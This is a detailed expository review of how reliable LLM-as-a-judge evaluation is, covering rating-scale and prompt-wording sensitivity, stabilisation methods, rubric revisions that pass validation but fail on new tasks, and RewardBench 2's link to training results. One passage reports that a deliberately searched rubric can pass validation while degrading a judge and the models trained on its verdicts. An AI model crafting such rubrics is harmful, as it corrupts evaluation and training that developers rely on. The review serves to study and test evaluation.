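Much of the instability in coherence ratings comes from the five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the average loss from rewording fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Most of the changed ratings moved by only one step on the scale.

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) kept the criteria the same and varied how the prompt presented the scale. The standard prompt described the levels from 1 to 5. Other versions listed them from 5 to 1 or in random order, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. The researchers also tried adding a reference answer worth 5 points. This table gives the share of 2,780 scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, one of their four datasets.

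| Judge | Levels from 5 to 1 | Letters | Roman numerals | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 19.9% | 19.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 25.1% | 28.9% | 37.6% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 30.5% | 33.0% | 36.5% |

These rates include any variation between runs that remained at temperature 0. Most changes were small. When the prompt listed the levels from 5 to 1, GPT-4o's scores differed from its original ones by a mean absolute 0.29 points across all scores, and by about 1.2 points across those that changed.

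Adding a reference answer is a different kind of change because it gives the judge new information. A judge should revise some scores when it sees what a perfect answer looks like, and adding one generally brought scores closer to human ratings. But when the reference answer was worth only 1 to 4 points, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give other answers scores close to that of the reference.

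The correlation with human scores changed much less than the individual scores did. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.567 with the standard prompt and between 0.563 and 0.595 with the four changes of order or label. A developer who looked only at the correlation could miss that a fifth of the scores had changed.

Li and colleagues recommend unusual formats, such as listing levels from 5 to 1, to improve accuracy, but the evidence for this is weak. That order raised Qwen3-8B's correlation with human scores from 0.509 to 0.522 on BiGGen Bench but lowered it from 0.504 to 0.489 on another dataset, FLASK.

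The choice of scale matters for newer models too. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, tested five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models rated texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales, which differed in length, in whether they allowed fractions, and in whether they included negative numbers. To compare them, the researchers converted each score r on a scale from a to b to a number between 0 and 1:

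z = (r − a) / (b − a)

Changing one feature of the scale moved z by about 0.10 on average and put about 20% of texts in a different third of the scale, for example from "not toxic" to "moderately toxic". The models ran with default or recommended sampling settings, so some of this movement may be variation between runs.

Rounding explains part of the effect. A three-point scale without fractions allows only 0, 0.5 and 1, and rounding evenly spread scores to those values would move them by 0.125 on average. Jo and colleagues measured a shift of 0.146 between the versions with and without fractions. On a 21-point scale, rounding would move scores by only about 0.013, but the measured shift was 0.078.

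Toxicity was the most sensitive task, with 29% to 40% of texts changing category, compared with 8% to 10% for sentiment. The models seem to have treated 0 as "not toxic" even on scales from −5 to +5, where 0 is the midpoint. A harmless text would then get z = 0.5 on that scale and z = 0 on a scale from 0 to 10. Jo and colleagues recommend scales that start at 0 for qualities that can only be absent or present.

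Adding a detailed rubric barely changed these results. Both measures of sensitivity changed by at most 0.007. The rubrics described what to look for in a text but did not determine how the models turned an impression into a score.

### Five wordings of one instruction

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared more wordings for each item than Bellibatlu and colleagues did. They had Claude 3 Opus reword the original prompts of several established judges, four times each. Five models then judged dialogue, factual answers, summaries and other texts with the original prompt and each rewording, at a temperature close to 0.

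Their main measure is Fleiss' κ, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two sets of verdicts, with 1 for perfect agreement. Five runs of the same prompt reached 0.89. With five different wordings, the values were much lower:

| Task | κ across five wordings, average of five models |
|---|---|
| Whether an answer follows from the given evidence | 0.69 |
| Whether a factual answer is correct | 0.47 |
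| Whether a reply in a dialogue is interesting | 0.39 |
| Overall quality of an open-ended answer | 0.28 |
| Overall quality of a reply in a dialogue | 0.26 |

The overall average in the paper's results table is 0.40, although the text gives 0.24. Both figures are far below the baseline of 0.89, but that baseline depends heavily on temperature. At a temperature of 0.7, five runs of one prompt had a κ of only 0.39, about the same as five wordings at a temperature near 0. A tester who compared wordings at 0.7 without repeating any of them could easily mistake noise for an effect of wording.

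The rewordings may not all mean the same thing. One replaces "understandable" with "clear and easy to comprehend", which is arguably a stricter standard for a reply. Annotators gave pairs of prompts an average of 76 out of 100 for setting the same task. But ten human annotators who worked with the same wordings reached a κ of 0.80, so differences in meaning probably explain only part of the models' disagreement.

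Rewording also changed which model ranked first. Subasic and colleagues had a judge score four models with each wording. A model's rank changed in 43% of comparisons between wordings on factual questions from the SQuAD dataset, but never on one set of everyday dialogues. Yet the judges' individual verdicts were more stable on factual questions than on open-ended ones. Rankings also depend on how far apart the models' scores are, and four capable models may score almost the same on simple factual questions, so small changes in score could reorder them.

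No wording was clearly best. On three datasets with human scores, the original prompt ranked third or fourth of the five wordings, but its correlation with the human scores was at most 0.02 below the best wording's. As with the rating scales, wordings with similar correlations could still give different verdicts.

### Reversing the criterion

Fewer studies have tested responsiveness. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* using HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with scoring criteria written by doctors. They sampled 1,000 conversations and had the language model Mistral-7B reverse the criterion for each. A judge then decided whether the same answer met each version of the criterion. An answer that met one version should have failed the other.

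Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, judged answers written by Gemma and by Llama. Its verdict changed as it should in 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and in 32.2% for Llama's.

| Verdicts on the original and reversed criterion | Answers by Gemma | Answers by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| One met, the other violated | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Both violated | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| Both met | 0.8% | 3.1% |

A judge guessing at random would have changed its verdict half the time, so this judge was not guessing. It usually said that the answer violated the criterion. If each reversed criterion had been the exact opposite of the original, every answer would have met one of the two, and half of all verdicts should have been "met". Only 9% of the verdicts on Gemma's answers and 19% of those on Llama's were.

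This pattern could mean that the judge hardly used the criteria, but it could also come from faulty reversals. Suppose the original criterion is "advises the patient to see a doctor" and the reversed one is "advises the patient not to see a doctor". An answer that never mentions doctors meets neither, so a judge that marks both as unmet is correct. The exact opposite of the original would be "does not advise the patient to see a doctor". Bagaria and colleagues inspected the reversed criteria by hand but give no error rate, and Mistral-7B, a small model, could easily confuse the two kinds of reversal.

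The researchers ran their models at a temperature of 1, so noise may also have affected the results. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often judges ignore a rubric, and weak evidence about stronger judges. A better test would use criteria that are exact opposites, have people label a sample of answers under both, and repeat some verdicts with the criteria unchanged.

Another experiment by the same team kept the criterion fixed and changed the answer. Mistral-7B wrote one answer to meet the criterion and one to violate it, which produced 493 usable pairs. The judge accepted 59% of the answers meant to meet the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it. So the judge responded only weakly to the content of the answers, unless many of them failed to meet or violate the criterion as intended.

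Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criteria alone. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each of the two verdicts, was 80% to 88%. They see this as a sign that a rubric's wording influences the verdict, but some criteria are also harder to meet than others. For example, a classifier could learn that answers rarely give an exact dose and predict most failures correctly, even if the judge assessed every answer carefully.

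### The Judge Reliability Harness

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that tests judges' stability and responsiveness by rewriting the answers rather than the rubric. To test stability, the tool changes an answer's layout, paraphrases it, or makes it longer or shorter without changing its content. To test responsiveness, it rewrites the answer so that the correct verdict is reversed. People can review the rewritten answers before the judges see them. The tool also submits unchanged answers several times to measure variation between runs.

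The team tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges on several benchmarks. The judges give a yes-or-no verdict on harmful content in FORTRESS and HarmBench, and score student essays from 1 to 6 in PERSUADE. The table shows how often the verdict matched the expected one, averaged over the four judges.

| Change to the answer | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
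| None (repeated runs) | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| New layout (three versions) | 72.5–82.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 35.0–52.5% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Longer version | 65.0% | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| Correct verdict reversed | 50.0% | 63.3% | Not tested |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes do more damage than paraphrases. Their results support this on HarmBench and PERSUADE but not on FORTRESS. The scores also combine instability with ordinary mistakes. A judge that gives an essay 4 points both before and after a paraphrase is stable, but it fails the test if the expected score is 3.

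The repeated runs are a partial check, if the team scored them in the same way. On PERSUADE, the judges matched the expected score on only 37.5% of unchanged essays, and two of the three layout changes produced higher rates, so the low match rate there may have little to do with layout. Each benchmark has only ten source items, so a single item can move a judge's result by 10 points.

On AgentHarm, which contains records of AI agents carrying out harmful tasks, the tool edited 16 records to violate the rubric and another 16 to satisfy it. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in this test, caught 11 of the violations and accepted 15 of the satisfactory records. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 14 and accepted 12. Each judge did better on one half of the test, but differences of three records could be due to chance. Reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 records with violations, so automatic rewrites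 of complex material still need human checks.

A developer can run the tool before and after a fix to see whether the judge has become less stable or less responsive. Because the tool leaves the judge's prompt unchanged, the developer must do any rewording of the rubric separately.

### Attempts to make verdicts more stable

The simplest remedy is to run the same prompt several times and take the majority verdict. In Yagubyan's experiment, a single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and the majority of 11 runs matched it 95% of the time. For the less stable half of the pairs, the majority of 15 runs agreed with it only 90% of the time. Voting reduces noise but not the effect of wording, because more runs only give a better estimate of the verdict that this prompt tends to produce.

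Subasic and colleagues instead combined verdicts from their five wordings. The table shows the correlation with human scores on three datasets. The strict majority rule gives a verdict only when more than half of the wordings produce the same one.

| Dataset | Original prompt alone | Average of five wordings | Strict majority | Strict majority, otherwise the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPHELD | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
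| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Averaging helped on all three datasets. The strict majority seems to do even better, but it leaves out the items on which the wordings disagree, which are probably the hardest. On tasks with a rating scale, more than half of the wordings agreed in only 59% of cases. When the strict majority rule used the average for the remaining items, it beat plain averaging on only one dataset.

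Running five wordings of a prompt costs five times as much as running one. To save money, Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict when the first verdict would match the consensus, so they could skip the other wordings. This cut the average from five calls to about two and recovered 86% of the full procedure's decisions. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from repetition rather than varied wording, because they did not compare their method with five runs of a single prompt at a higher temperature.

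A different approach is to fix the interpretation of the rubric in advance. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, propose a method called RULERS, which works in three steps:

1. A language model turns the rubric into a checklist with rules for evidence, and the system stores this version and uses it unchanged for every text.
2. The judge marks each item on the checklist as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence from the text, which the system checks where it can.
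3. A statistical model, fitted to 200 examples with human scores, converts the results to the human scale.

Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human scores using a form of kappa that penalizes large differences more than small ones. On a set of student essays, GPT-4o's agreement was 0.44 when it applied the rubric directly and 0.71 with RULERS. This comparison gives RULERS an advantage, because the direct method did not use the 200 human scores. The researchers gave the other methods the same adjustment in further tests and report that it does not account for the gain. On a set of summaries, RULERS did worse than a simpler checklist method with both Llama judges.

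They also report that RULERS is more stable when the rubric is reworded. The original wording can still affect scores even when the checklist is stored, because the model that writes the checklist might produce a different one from a reworded rubric, or even from a second run on the same rubric. Storing the checklist ensures that the judge scores every text against the same version, which makes scores easier to compare and gives testers a fixed checklist to test.

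### Testing a fix across several wordings

A test result applies to a specific model and its exact prompt, as Yagubyan also notes. How the prompt is sent to the model can matter too. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent items to Claude Haiku 4.5 in batches of fifty through an agent program, its agreement with itself on unchanged coherence prompts fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. A developer should therefore test a fix in the same set-up that the judge will use.

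Rewording the prompt can by itself produce gains as large as those from many fixes. The judge's accuracy under two wordings can differ by at most the share of pairs on which its choices differ. When picking the better answer, the typical judge in JudgeSense changed its choice on about 7% of pairs, which would be 14 pairs in a test of 200. If each change is equally likely to help or hurt, the net effect has a standard deviation of √14 = 3.7 pairs, or about 2 points. A harmless rewording could easily raise or lower accuracy by 3 points.

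Suppose a developer adds a warning against rewarding length to a judge's prompt, and the judge's accuracy on 200 pairs rises from 70% to 73%. To check this gain, the developer writes four more versions of the plain prompt and adds the same warning to each. The developer also tests a new rubric in the same way. The results below are invented and show the number of correct verdicts.

| Wording | Plain prompt | With warning | Change | With rubric | Change |
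|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 140 | 146 | +6 | 145 | +5 |
| 2 | 145 | 144 | −1 | 150 | +5 |
| 3 | 143 | 147 | +4 | 147 | +4 |
| 4 | 147 | 146 | −1 | 153 | +6 |
| 5 | 145 | 147 | +2 | 150 | +5 |
| Average | 144 | 146 | +2 | 149 | +5 |

With the plain prompt, the judge gets between 140 and 147 verdicts right depending on the wording, a spread of 3.5 points. The original gain of 3 points is smaller than that spread, so it is no evidence that the warning helps. Switching to wording 4 without the warning would have raised the score more. Across all five wordings, the warning adds only 1 point on average, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to +2.9.

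The rubric's gain on the original wording was even smaller, at 2.5 points (95% interval 2.1 to 2.9), but there was a gain with every wording. Comparing scores with and without a fix for each wording can therefore reveal an effect smaller than the spread between wordings.

These intervals account for the choice of wording but not the choice of test items. A net gain of five pairs in 200 is too small to be significant in McNemar's test, so the developer would need more pairs to show that the rubric helps in general. The developer should also vary the wording of the warning and the rubric.

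The developer still has to check that the judge responds to its instructions. To test this for the length warning, the developer could add pairs for which the rubric explicitly asks for a detailed answer. The judge should still choose the fuller answer in these pairs, and failing to do so would suggest that it now penalizes length even when the rubric asks for detail.

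## Rubric changes that pass validation and fail on other tasks

A rubric change can raise a judge's accuracy under every wording of the prompt, but only on the kinds of question in the test. Developers usually revise a rubric, compare the judge's verdicts with human labels on a validation set, and keep the revision if agreement holds steady or rises. They then use the judge on other tasks, often without labels to check its verdicts.

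The labelled set used in this process can be very small. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a judge whose developers had 30 labelled samples. They took worked examples for the judge's prompt from 20 of them and checked the result on the other 10. Average agreement with the human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86. The developers then used the judge to grade all the remaining test questions, which could easily include whole kinds of question that the 10 samples missed.

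### How a loss can stay hidden

Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, define this failure with two conditions. Let R be the original rubric and R′ the revised one, and let A be the judge's rate of agreement with the human labels, either on the validation set V or on the new task T. The revision passes validation if agreement there falls by no more than a small tolerance ε:

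A(R′, V) ≥ A(R, V) − ε

It fails on the new task if agreement there falls by more than a margin τ:

A(R′, T) < A(R, T) − τ

The definition doesn't set values for ε or τ, so a developer has to decide how large a loss matters. If τ is close to zero, about half of the revisions with no real effect will seem to fail on the new task by chance.

Both conditions can hold even if every label is correct. Suppose a revised rubric favours brief answers. It raises accuracy by 8 points on factual questions, where padding used to mislead the judge, and lowers it by 8 points on requests for advice, where the judge now rejects useful detail. If w is the share of factual questions, overall accuracy changes by

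8w − 8(1 − w) = 8(2w − 1) points

| Set of questions | Factual questions | Requests for advice | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| New task | 10% | 90% | −6.4 points |

A larger validation set with the same mix of questions would only make the estimate of zero more precise. If 60% of the validation questions were factual, the revision would look like a 1.6-point improvement.

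### Results of ordinary revision

Ding and colleagues measured how often ordinary revision has this effect, using four pairs of human-preference datasets, two on helpfulness and two on harmlessness. For each pair, they tuned a rubric on one dataset and tested it on the other. The judge was Qwen3-14B, and each test set had 1,000 items.

| Validation data → new task | Validation, original rubric | Validation, revised | New task, original rubric | New task, revised |
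|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback → real-world questions | 72.8% | 73.8% | 61.9% | 60.4% |
| UltraFeedback → creative writing | 72.8% | 73.8% | 59.1% | 58.2% |
| SafeRLHF → RMB | 68.6% | 72.2% | 82.6% | 85.0% |
| Anthropic → SafeRLHF | 67.4% | 68.7% | 69.8% | 65.1% |

Accuracy on the new task fell in three pairs and rose in one, mostly by small amounts. Only the loss of 4.7 points in the last pair is clear evidence of harm. By McNemar's test, that loss is significant unless the revision changed more than 550 of the 1,000 verdicts from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The loss of 1.5 points on real-world questions would be significant only if the revision changed 51 or fewer verdicts in this way.

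Ding and colleagues also gave the revised rubrics to two other judges without further tuning. Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on the new tasks changed by at most 1 point. DeepSeek-V3 lost between 2.0 and 3.8 points in three pairs and gained 8.1 on RMB. Across all 12 combinations of judge and pair, the revisions raised accuracy on the validation data by an average of 1.3 points and lowered it on the new task by an average of 0.5. The validation gains did not carry over reliably, but ordinary revision rarely lowered accuracy on the new task by much.

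These results may overstate the harm. According to one part of the paper's appendix, the tuning used no data from the new task. But according to another part, the researchers chose, for every method, the rubric with the lowest accuracy on separate data from the new task among those that passed validation. If they did this for ordinary revision too, the table shows unfavourable outcomes rather than typical ones.

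A set of randomly generated rubrics lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the new tasks by 2.1 to 4.7 points. These rubrics were roughly the worst of up to 30 candidates, so the losses do not show what a typical rewrite does. When Ding and colleagues deliberately searched for harmful rubrics, they also found that a rubric can pass validation and still cause large losses on a new task, and that these losses can carry over to models trained on the judge's verdicts.

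The differences between tasks were often larger than the effect of any ordinary revision. With the original rubric, Qwen3-14B was 10.9 points less accurate on real-world questions than on UltraFeedback, but 14 points more accurate on RMB than on SafeRLHF. A judge's validation accuracy is therefore a poor estimate of its accuracy on other tasks, even with an unrevised rubric.

### Reusing the same validation items

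A revision can also fail on new items of the same kind. When a developer tries many rubrics and keeps the best, part of that rubric's score is luck. Suppose 30 revisions are all exactly as good as the original, and each changes 10% of the verdicts from right to wrong or from wrong to right, independently of the others. On 100 validation items, the net change for each revision has a standard deviation of √10 ≈ 3.2 items, and the best of the 30 will typically score about 6 points higher than the original. With 1,000 items, this apparent gain shrinks to about 2 points.

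Testing a judge on labelled items that were not used for tuning can show whether a gain carries over to new items. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tuned the prompt of a judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, on 540 labelled texts. The judge's agreement with people, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.555 on those texts and 0.350 on 108 others. Kimi K3, which was not used in the tuning, scored 0.71 on both sets with the same prompt.

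Kochelka and colleagues suspect overfitting, but the evidence is only suggestive. The share of DeepSeek's scores that exactly matched the human scores fell from 54.8% to 48.1%, and with 108 texts a drop that small could be chance.

### Agreement among judges

A developer with no human labels might instead clarify the parts of the rubric on which several judges disagree. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this with five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. An editor model rewrote the clauses that had caused the most disagreement, without seeing human labels.

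| Dataset | Change in agreement among judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries) | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| USR Topical-Chat (dialogue) | +0.027 | +0.005 |

(Agreement with people uses a different measure in each row, so those figures are not comparable with one another.)

Only the increase in agreement among judges on SummEval met the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance. None of the changes in agreement with people was significant after correction for multiple tests. An editor who clarifies an ambiguous clause without human labels may choose a reading that the annotators did not share, and all five judges can then agree on the wrong interpretation. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement among judges to find unclear clauses, and a small set of human labels or the original annotation instructions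 to decide what those clauses should mean.

### Labels from the intended task

In general, nothing can fully replace labels from the task the judge will work on. Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved a version of this in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* for judges that report the probability that an answer is correct. Without further assumptions, no method that combines labelled data from one task with unlabelled data from another can guarantee accurate probabilities on the second task.

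Suppose a judge gives every answer on a new task a score of 0.8. Without labels, we can't tell whether 25% or 75% of the answers are correct. Any single corrected probability will be off by at least 25 points in one of those cases.

A few labels can help with this kind of correction. When Afrin and Shihab fitted corrections on one of eight task types and applied them to another, the corrections did harm in 34% of cases. A simpler correction fitted to 16 labels from the intended task did harm in only 9%. Most of the judges were small models, and each test used only 24 answers. The experiment adjusted the judges' scores rather than their instructions, so it is only indirect evidence about rubrics.

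Checking a rubric takes more data. If a revision changes 20% of the verdicts, a test needs about 380 pairs from the intended task for an 80% chance of detecting a 6.4-point loss in accuracy. Only changed verdicts affect the difference in accuracy, so when the judge must choose between two answers, a developer can run both rubrics on 380 unlabelled pairs and have people label only the 76 or so on which the verdict changed. The annotators should not know which rubric produced which verdict. These labels measure the change in accuracy, but not the accuracy of either rubric.

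The answers in the sample should come from the models the judge will grade. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that validation can fail even when the prompts are identical, because a model may answer in a new style that interacts with the judge's biases. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that reusing one set of human labels for several models can seriously distort comparisons between them if the judge's error rates differ even moderately across models.

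### Results by type of question

In the constructed example with factual questions and requests for advice, scoring the two types separately would have revealed the problem in the validation set. Overall agreement can hide large differences between groups of items. For example, Han and Kim's procedure edited only 5 of HealthBench's 34 criteria, and those 5 applied to 15% of the test items. A 10-point drop in accuracy on those items would have lowered overall accuracy by only 1.5 points.

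Kochelka and colleagues found such a difference in their own judges. They were testing whether language models describe false data less faithfully than true data, and had judges rate the descriptions from 1 to 5. DeepSeek rated descriptions of false data 0.177 points lower than descriptions of true data, while Kimi rated them 0.049 points lower. This problem was not visible in DeepSeek's agreement with human scores on the tuning texts, where it was within one point 80.9% of the time.

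Kimi was also biased. Its ratings were higher than the human ratings by 0.35 points for true data and 0.16 for false data. This difference of 0.19 is about four times the effect that Kimi's ratings seemed to show, so even that small effect could come from the judge's bias.

Separate scores require enough labels for each type. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) checked a judge separately on questions from an engineering forum and a cooking forum, with 60 items from each. At 70% agreement, 60 items give a margin of error of about ±12 points, which is too wide to reveal an 8-point loss.

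### Reading the changed verdicts

A developer who doesn't know in advance which types of question to separate may find them by reading the verdicts that a revision changed. For example, most of the new mistakes might be on requests for advice. Ding and colleagues also recommend checking individual cases and validating on more kinds of task.

Checking individual verdicts can also help find faults that are hard to see from a high score. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), one judge passed every description as faithful. It agreed with the researchers on 102 of 105 descriptions but missed all three inaccurate ones.

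Han and Kim found another fault in a HealthBench criterion that a response meets only if it does *not* ask the user for more information. When a response consisted only of a follow-up question, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response failed the criterion, but then marked the criterion as met. Rewriting the criterion in positive terms might fix this.

### When people disagree about the right label

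Checking a judge against one human label per item assumes that each item has a single right label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines tasks where an item can have more than one. For example, people may reasonably disagree about whether a reply is toxic, and one person may find both labels defensible. Usually each rater must pick one label, and the majority's choice becomes the item's label. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking each rater for a "response set", which contains every label the rater considers reasonable.

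The two methods can give very different pictures of the same item. Suppose 30% of raters think that only "toxic" is reasonable, 30% think that only "not toxic" is, and 40% accept both. If nine in ten of those who accept both pick "not toxic" when they have to choose, the share of raters who answer "toxic" is

0.30 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.34

The official label is then "not toxic", although 70% of raters would have accepted "toxic".

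This can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge or rubric. In the following invented example, 60 items have one clear label and either label is reasonable for the other 40.

| | Right on the 60 clear items | Matches the majority on the 40 ambiguous items | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric A | 48 | 36 | 84% |
| Rubric B | 57 | 20 | 77% |

Rubric A wins even though it leads to 12 real mistakes and rubric B leads to only 3. Rubric A wins because it matches the raters' habits on ambiguous items, so its advantage could disappear on a new task whose raters have different habits.

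The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers nine commercial models and 11 rating tasks. Judges selected with single labels performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets, so the choice of labels can matter more than most of the rubric revisions that Ding and colleagues tested.

Response sets require new annotation. A developer who already has several single labels per item can instead report agreement separately for items on which the raters were unanimous. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that, with general rubrics for instruction following, judges agreed with people significantly more often when all three annotators agreed. A revision that improves agreement only on contested items may have made the judge imitate the raters' habits without correcting any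 clear mistakes. For new yes-or-no labels, Guerdan and colleagues note that adding a "maybe" option captures the same information as response sets if raters choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

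## RewardBench 2: whether benchmark scores predict the results of training

Human labels from the intended task can show that a revised rubric improves a judge's verdicts. A developer who plans to train on those verdicts also needs to know whether better verdicts produce a better policy. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this for their benchmark, *RewardBench 2*. They found that reward models' scores on the benchmark predicted the results of best-of-N sampling well but the results of reinforcement learning badly.

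### One right answer among four

RewardBench 2 is an answer-key benchmark with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased questions that people asked chatbots. The original RewardBench took its prompts from existing tests of language models, so its scores could agree with results on those tests partly because the questions overlapped. Malik and colleagues checked their prompts against 20 widely used tests and found no overlap.

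| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Math | 183 | They reach a wrong result |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request that calls for a refusal |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, but several other answers are equally right |

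In the first five domains, the judge picks the one right answer from four, so guessing scores 25%. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one prompt in Ties counts almost five times as much as one in Focus.

The quality of the answer key varies by domain. In the instruction-following domain, a program checked whether answers followed the rules, and people checked every math item. In the factuality domain, two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided which answers were accurate. Malik and colleagues dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the judges disagreed and spot-checked the rest, but a bias that both judges share could still have affected the key.

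The Ties domain tests whether a reward model has strong preferences among equally good answers. One prompt asks for a color of the rainbow. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 2.0 points, "green" 1.5 and the wrong answer "brown" 1.2. It gets credit for ranking both correct answers above the wrong one. The second part of the score requires the gap between green and brown to be larger than the gap between red and green. The model loses that part because the gaps are 0.3 and 0.5 points. A policy trained on these rewards would gain more reward by switching from green to red than by switching from brown to green.

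These were some of the scores at publication:

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 82.7 | 74.3 |
| Instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 41.9 | 44.4 |
| Math | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 74.9 | 61.7 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 89.6 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 86.2 | 90.7 |
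| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 | 76.4 |
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 | 72.8 |

The top average has a margin of error of about 2 points. The first and last judges in the table are the two reward models that had similar accuracy on JudgeBiasBench's original pairs but very different bias sensitivity. All these scores date from 2025. Generative judges have since improved so much on JudgeBench that current ones would probably also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 on RewardBench 2.

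Malik and colleagues tested each generative judge in two ways, asking it to pick the best of the four answers or to rate each one from 1 to 10, and reported the better result. When rating, the judges tended to give several of the four answers the same score. A policy trained on these scores can't learn which of the tied answers is better.

### Best-of-16 sampling with 113 reward models

For the first test, the team used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models then rated the same 16 answers, and the team scored each reward model's highest-rated answer.

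The average RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the average result on these tests. Of the six domains, Factuality had the strongest correlation. Focus and Ties had weaker correlations, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the lack of any test that directly measures those skills.

The choice of policy probably raised the correlation. The team also tried stronger policies, but most of those policies' 16 answers were already correct, so the reward model's choice mattered less. The correlation is therefore best evidence for a policy that still makes many mistakes. *PRMB* (2026), a counselling dialogue benchmark from a different team, found a rank correlation of 0.63 (p ≈ 0.067) between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N results with four policies, with quality measured by similarity to a counsellor's reply.

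### PPO training with 17 reward models

The second test used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO makes an answer more likely if its reward was higher than expected, and less likely if it was lower. Another trained model estimates the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the average reward of a group of answers. PPO also limits how much a single update can change the policy.

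Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, as in this formula from Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and π and π₀ are the probabilities of that answer under the current policy and the starting policy. The constant β sets the size of the penalty. With β = 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used, an answer that is 1,000 times as likely as it was under the starting policy loses 0.35 points. The penalty is included because a reward model is less reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on.

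Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting each run from the same Tulu policy. Before PPO, that policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The next table groups the results. "Matched" means that the reward model was built on a Tulu model and its training data included the kind of prompts used in PPO.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine good ones, matched | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
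| Three poor ones, matched | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

(The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of tests, so they are not comparable with each other.)

RewardBench 2 identified the poor reward models, but above a score of about 50, a higher score made almost no difference to the trained policies. The nine good, matched models differed by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them differed by only 1.2.

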